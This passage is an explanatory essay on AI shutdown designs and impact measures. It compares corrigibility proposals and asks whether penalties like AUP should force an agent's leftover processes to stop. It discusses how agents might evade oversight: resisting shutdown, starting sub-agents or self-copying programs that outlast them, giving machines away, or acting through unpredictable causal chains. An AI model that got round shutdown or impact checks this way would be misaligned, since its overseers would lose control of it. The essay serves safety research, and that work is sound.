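People may also come to rely on the AI, perhaps for their survival, if it fails to reach the button for years. It might then find a way to shut itself down. People might be able to go back to an earlier AI, but if a widely publicised discovery had made the shutdown possible, earlier AIs might be able to use it too. Conitzer recommends locking the inner sandbox with puzzles that an AI will either solve straight away or never solve. Carey and Everitt's caution condition would rule out this kind of dependence, because shutting down would do people serious harm.

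### How the designs compare

| Design | Does the agent halt? | Do sub-agents halt? | Do plain machines halt? | Is the resulting state acceptable? | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortable plans (Yudkowsky) | With a separate off-switch | Yes, on the abort instruction | Yes, on the abort instruction | Yes, by definition | None |
| Five conditions (Soares and colleagues) | Yes | They must obey shutdown commands | Not covered | Depends on the shutdown goal | The wrong reward for shutdown leads to interference |
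| Corrected reward (Holtman) | It switches to its shutdown goal | If running on would cost enough reward | If running on would cost enough reward | To a minimum standard | The switch of goals works, under constraints |
| Shutdown instructability (Carey and Everitt) | Yes | Yes | Not required | Yes, on average | People benefit on average |
| Same-length preferences (Thornley) | It doesn't resist | Exact copies don't resist | Not covered | Not covered | No resistance where resisting is costly |
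| Five-part utility (Nayebi) | Yes | Yes, by inheritance | Not covered | Assumed | Exact for one round, with a limit on failures over many |
| Shutdown as a goal (Conitzer) | Once it is capable enough | It should never start them | Not covered | Intended, but undefined | Informal, under strong assumptions |

Parts of these designs could work together. Causal indifference would give an agent a reason to spend resources on stop functions if designers extended it to plain machines as well as sub-agents. Caution, applied at every step, would rule out plans in which using those functions did serious harm. Designers would still need to list which processes must stop, such as a furnace, and which should keep running, such as a freezer.

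## Should an impact measure guarantee that ongoing operations stop?

Probably not, although an impact measure should at least not discourage agents from making their machines easy to stop. Turner asked the question in 2018 without arguing for either answer. Others have made relevant points, mostly while discussing other topics, so much of the case on each side has to be inferred from how AUP works.

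Guaranteeing that ongoing operations stop would be stricter than shutdown safety. Whenever someone disabled the agent, every process it had started would have to stop within some fixed time, even harmless ones. Designers could enforce this in AUP by adding the prohibitive penalty of 1.01 to any action that starts a process able to outlast the agent.

### Reasons to require it

People may switch off an agent because of a fault in something it built. Suppose a warehouse agent writes a program to reorder stock, and a bug makes the program order ten times too much. The staff notice the excess deliveries and switch off the agent, but the program keeps ordering.

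In a comment on *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*, Yudkowsky's 2022 challenge to write down principles of corrigibility, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano ranked several ways an AI might respond when someone asks it to turn off. The best was to turn off promptly and "clean up" by shutting off other systems too. Turning off without cleaning up was worse, and staying on or deliberately leaving debris was worse still.

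Christiano was describing a cooperative agent that stays on long enough to clean up, which an agent that has lost power can't do. The aim was to keep people "informed and in control". If the warehouse staff had a list of the agent's programs and a way to end each one, they would be in control even if nothing stopped automatically. They could also keep the programs that worked. So Christiano's ranking supports giving people the means to stop things more than stopping everything. Automatic stopping has a clear advantage only when nobody knows a program exists.

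A better argument for a guarantee is that AUP's limit on leftover processes depends on the agent's forecasts. Suppose an agent expects a pump to reduce attainable utility by 0.0001 a day, but the pump is slowly undermining a road and the true figure is 0.01. If people switch off the agent on day 3 and the pump stops too, the damage is limited to 0.03, even if nobody has thought about the road. If the pump keeps running unnoticed until day 50, the damage is 0.5.

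The agent would still have to predict that the pump's stop function will work, and could be wrong about that too. However, engineers can test a stop function such as a timer in an afternoon, while they have no way to test a forecast of everything the pump might do to its surroundings.

A process can also stay within the impact budget and never end. In a 2019 discussion on LessWrong, a reader pointed out that an event with little impact now may have a large impact later. Leaving a vase unbroken seems harmless until someone hits their head on it, and a furnace in an empty valley may be harmless until people build houses there. Stopping the furnace would remove that risk, but a guarantee that operations stop wouldn't address finished effects like the vase. The fact that a process is still running is also a weak reason to forbid it if it does no harm and people can end it at any time.

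Small processes left running can also add up. If 10,000 agents each leave on a pump that takes 0.01 per cent of a river's flow, the river runs dry. Turner hoped that a good impact measure would keep the combined impact of many agents within the sum of their budgets. That might not save the river, because 10,000 small budgets can add up to a large one. Each agent would also need to know about the other pumps.

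But a guarantee might not protect the river either, because it takes effect only when people switch agents off, and all 10,000 could still be on. Designers could limit the total directly by giving the agents a shared budget for the river. They could also keep each agent's record from one epoch to the next, so that a pump it left running would reduce what it could do later.

### Reasons not to require it

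Stopping a process can do more harm than leaving it on. In a comment on Turner's 2018 list, a reader imagined an AI system tasked with cooling a data centre. Its plan would double the concentration of nitrogen in the atmosphere, but it could cheaply build machines to bring the nitrogen back to normal. The reader wanted an impact measure to allow the plan with these machines. Turner found this fairly reasonable, provided nothing went wrong with them. Turner also thought an agent should be able to make low-impact plans that would have a high impact if someone arbitrarily removed a component, such as the cooling.

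A guarantee would remove such components whenever people switched off the agent. Suppose an agent replaces a data centre's old cooling system with a new one. Attainable utility is 0.9 while the cooling works and 0.3 if the servers overheat, and the impact budget is 0.5. If the new system keeps running after the agent is off, it violates the guarantee. If it stops, the servers overheat and the impact is 0.6, which exceeds the budget. The agent can satisfy both requirements only if something else, such as the old system, takes over the cooling.

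Someone who favours a guarantee could reply that a proper stop includes a handover of this kind, much as Yudkowsky's abort instruction winds a plan down instead of cutting it off. That is a reasonable design, but it means that people mainly want the data centre to end up in a safe state and care much less whether the agent's own machines are still running.

A measure would also need a rule for which processes belong to the agent, and that rule can't include everything the agent causes. Another participant in the 2019 discussion observed that any computer doing important work gives off heat, which changes the weather and so changes whom people meet and which children they have. Similarly, a farm agent's feed order might delay a lorry driver, who then meets a future spouse at a service station. Their marriage would be an ongoing process that the agent helped to start.

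Narrower definitions have gaps. If designers counted only what the agent built, they would miss a program it downloaded and started. If they counted only what it owned, as Holtman suggested, the agent could give its machines away. If they counted only effects that are easy to predict, which is roughly how people assign responsibility to one another, one participant warned that the agent might deliberately act through chains of events too chaotic to predict.

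Turner's list requires that an impact measure not depend on complicated facts about what people want. Turner thought it very unlikely that any method could reliably pick out an agent's separate "effects" in every environment without such facts. AUP avoids the problem by measuring abilities instead, but guaranteeing that ongoing operations stop would bring it back. To decide that the warehouse program is the agent's operation but the marriage is the couple's, a measure seems to need some information about what people care about.

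This is much easier inside a single computer. Operating systems record which program started which, so a company could end an agent's programs, and most of what those programs had launched, without making value judgements. These records don't cover a server the agent has rented elsewhere or a person it has asked for help. A rough boundary may still be good enough for a company's off-switch, though it falls well short of the universal definition of impact that Turner was looking for.

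A built-in self-destruct also looks like offsetting, which Turner's list forbids even when the agent sets it up in advance. Turner mentioned other people's example of a cancer cure that also kills the patient when they would have died without it, but wasn't sure whether it counted as offsetting. A guarantee that ongoing operations stop could have a similar result, because a pacemaker that an agent designed and fitted would have to stop when someone switched off the agent.

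Most stop functions are less harmful than this. Putting out a furnace leaves the baked pots intact, whereas putting a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt undoes what the designers wanted. A measure might therefore allow agents to stop processes but not to undo results. This works when the benefit outlasts the process, as with the pots, but not for a pacemaker or a cooling system, which is useful only while it runs.

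A separate mechanism might be a better way to guarantee that ongoing operations stop. A guarantee is a fixed constraint, and Turner wanted impact measures to trade impact against the agent's goal continuously because fixed constraints seemed too rigid. (AUP already has a few fixed constraints, including its penalties of 1.01.) Nayebi's five-part utility ranks access to the off-switch above low impact, so an agent can't make up for losing the switch by having less impact elsewhere.

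An impact measure could still help such a mechanism. In 2015, Yudkowsky suggested that people might use a safe impact measure to construct a goal that makes an AI halt safely. The measure would distinguish safe ways of halting from harmful ones. A measure that required everything to stop would be less useful for this, because it would penalise the agent for leaving the data centre's cooling on.

However, a separate mechanism works only if the agent has already fitted its machines with timers or receivers. As the furnace example showed, both AUP and intent verification can discourage the agent from doing this. Designers who rely on a separate mechanism would therefore need to exempt stop functions from both penalties, with limits to exclude destructive ways of stopping a process, such as blowing up the factory.

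### Three weaker requirements

Instead of a full guarantee, designers could require only that people be able to stop each process, apply the guarantee only to sub-agents, or penalise an agent more for starting processes that are harder to stop. Three hypothetical cases show how these options would differ: a thermostat, a hired contractor and a program that copies itself.

Of these cases, only the self-copying program clearly ought to stop. If an agent has installed a thermostat and is switched off in January, a full guarantee would turn off the heating too, and the pipes may freeze. If the agent has hired a roofer, the roofer would have to stop work with the roof open to the rain.

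**People must be able to stop each process.** The thermostat meets this condition because people can turn its dial. The roofer's job meets it if the homeowner can cancel, so the agent would have to sign the contract in the homeowner's name and leave the roofer's phone number where people can find it. People don't need to be able to stop the roofer from taking other jobs.

The self-copying program shows that the word "each" is too weak. Suppose the program doubles every hour and a technician can delete 360 copies an hour. A single copy becomes 512 after nine hours, and from then on the program makes new copies faster than the technician can delete them. People can't stop the program even though they can stop any particular copy. The requirement would have to be that one instruction can stop every copy.

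**Only sub-agents must stop.** This rule would cover the helpers that Armstrong showed could escape the penalty, but it sorts the three cases poorly. The roofer pursues goals and adapts to obstacles, and so counts as an agent and has to stop work. A loose definition of an agent would also include a thermostat, which measures the temperature and acts to keep it near a target. A simple program that only copies itself might not count as an agent, although it is the most dangerous of the three.

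**Processes that are hard to stop cost more.** Let D be the number of hours people would need to stop a process safely with the agent already off, where "safely" means within the impact budget. Designers could add

μ × D

to the agent's penalty for starting the process, where μ is the charge per hour. Suppose μ is 0.001 after scaling.

- Turning down the thermostat takes a minute, so the charge is about 0.00002.
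- Cancelling the roofer's contract, covering the roof and paying the bill takes five hours, so the charge is 0.005.
- Hunting down the program's copies takes 10,000 hours, so the charge is 10. No goal is worth more than 1, so the agent never starts the program.
- If one instruction reaches every copy and the job takes an hour, the charge falls to 0.001.

This gives the agent a reason to build in a stop function where it matters most. It also works for the data centre. Switching off the cooling takes a second, but D includes the time needed to get another system running first.

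| Requirement | Thermostat | Hired roofer | Self-copying program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything stops with the agent | The heating goes off in winter | The roof is left open | Every copy stops |
| People can stop each process | Allowed | Allowed if the owner can cancel | Allowed, even if the copies outrun people |
| Only sub-agents stop | Depends on the definition | Has to stop work | May be exempt |
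| Hard-to-stop processes cost more | Almost no charge | Small charge | Forbidden unless one instruction stops every copy |

The charge handles these cases best, but it has problems. To calculate D, the agent would have to predict what people could do without its help, including whether they would discover the process. AUP, by contrast, calculates only what the agent itself could do. A process that is easy for its owners to stop may also be easy for a vandal to stop. Designers would also have to decide which processes count. If they included the lorry driver's marriage, which nobody could safely end, the farm agent could never order feed.

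Requiring that one instruction be able to stop everything would be cruder but easier to check, because people could try the instruction before relying on it. It would also let them keep the thermostat on. Neither option would help much if people had come to depend on a process, as Conitzer feared they might come to depend on an AI, because they could stop it only by losing something they needed.

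### Are impact measures the right tool at all?

Some researchers doubt that impact measures will do much for AI safety. When Oliver Habryka recommended a grant for Turner's research, he wrote that work on impact measures was very unlikely to bring much concrete progress on the core problems of AI alignment. He supported the grant partly because other researchers were excited about the work. In *best reasons for pessimism about impact measures* (2019), Turner asked people who shared these doubts to explain them, and offered several reasons after thinking for five minutes.

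One concern was that competition encourages developers to cut corners on safety, especially where it takes computing power or time. Impact measures would matter most if people knew how to build powerful AI but not how to align it. In that situation, Turner wrote, the first person to set the penalty too loosely or discard it "ends the game". A stop guarantee would require more of both computing power and time, because the agent would have to add a stop function to everything it started and test it. Developers under pressure might drop the guarantee first, or drop the whole penalty to avoid the guarantee.

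Turner also suggested that an impact measure might miss harmful actions if the agent couldn't predict events nearly as well as a person. This strengthens the case for stop functions, which can limit damage that nobody predicted, but it does so whether or not the agent has an impact penalty.

Rohin Shah raised a concern about usefulness in March 2019, writing that it was hard for an impact measure to be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and still let the AI do useful things. Guaranteeing that all ongoing operations stop would make this harder, since people could no longer rely on an agent to install their heating or cooling. A participant in the 2019 discussion thought AUP aimed only to prevent catastrophic side effects, so an AI made safe by AUP alone would still be unsafe for ordinary jobs such as inventing a better widget. If so, AUP was not meant to prevent problems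 as small as a forgotten program wasting electricity.

*Best reasons for pessimism about impact measures* quotes a more fundamental doubt, from Christiano's comment on Turner's 2018 list. Christiano wanted AI to help people through a difficult period, for example by enforcing agreements on dangerous technology and improving institutions, and this work is supposed to change the world a great deal. He expected failure to be gradual. AI would make the world change faster and become more complicated, people would understand less and less of it, and they would have to rely on AI to get anything done. He asked in what sense this outcome would have a higher impact than the one people wanted.

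Christiano thought low impact would be useful if everyone had agreed not to transform the world with AI and worried about doing so by accident, but considered that situation unlikely. Turner replied that limiting each agent's impact could help slow things down, and that low-impact AI might answer technical questions that would help researchers solve alignment. Turner was later "not that excited" about using impact measures to restrain advanced AI, and valued the research more for clarifying the underlying ideas.

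Leftover processes fit Christiano's picture well. People would find it hard to understand or steer a world that runs on thousands of programs whose original agents are long gone, even if each program is useful and within its budget. This makes it more important to keep track of what agents leave running, but also suggests that a limit on each agent's impact is the wrong way to do it. A guarantee wouldn't necessarily help either, because it takes effect only when someone switches an agent off, and Christiano expected people to feel they had no time to step back, since they wouldn't trust everyone else to wait.
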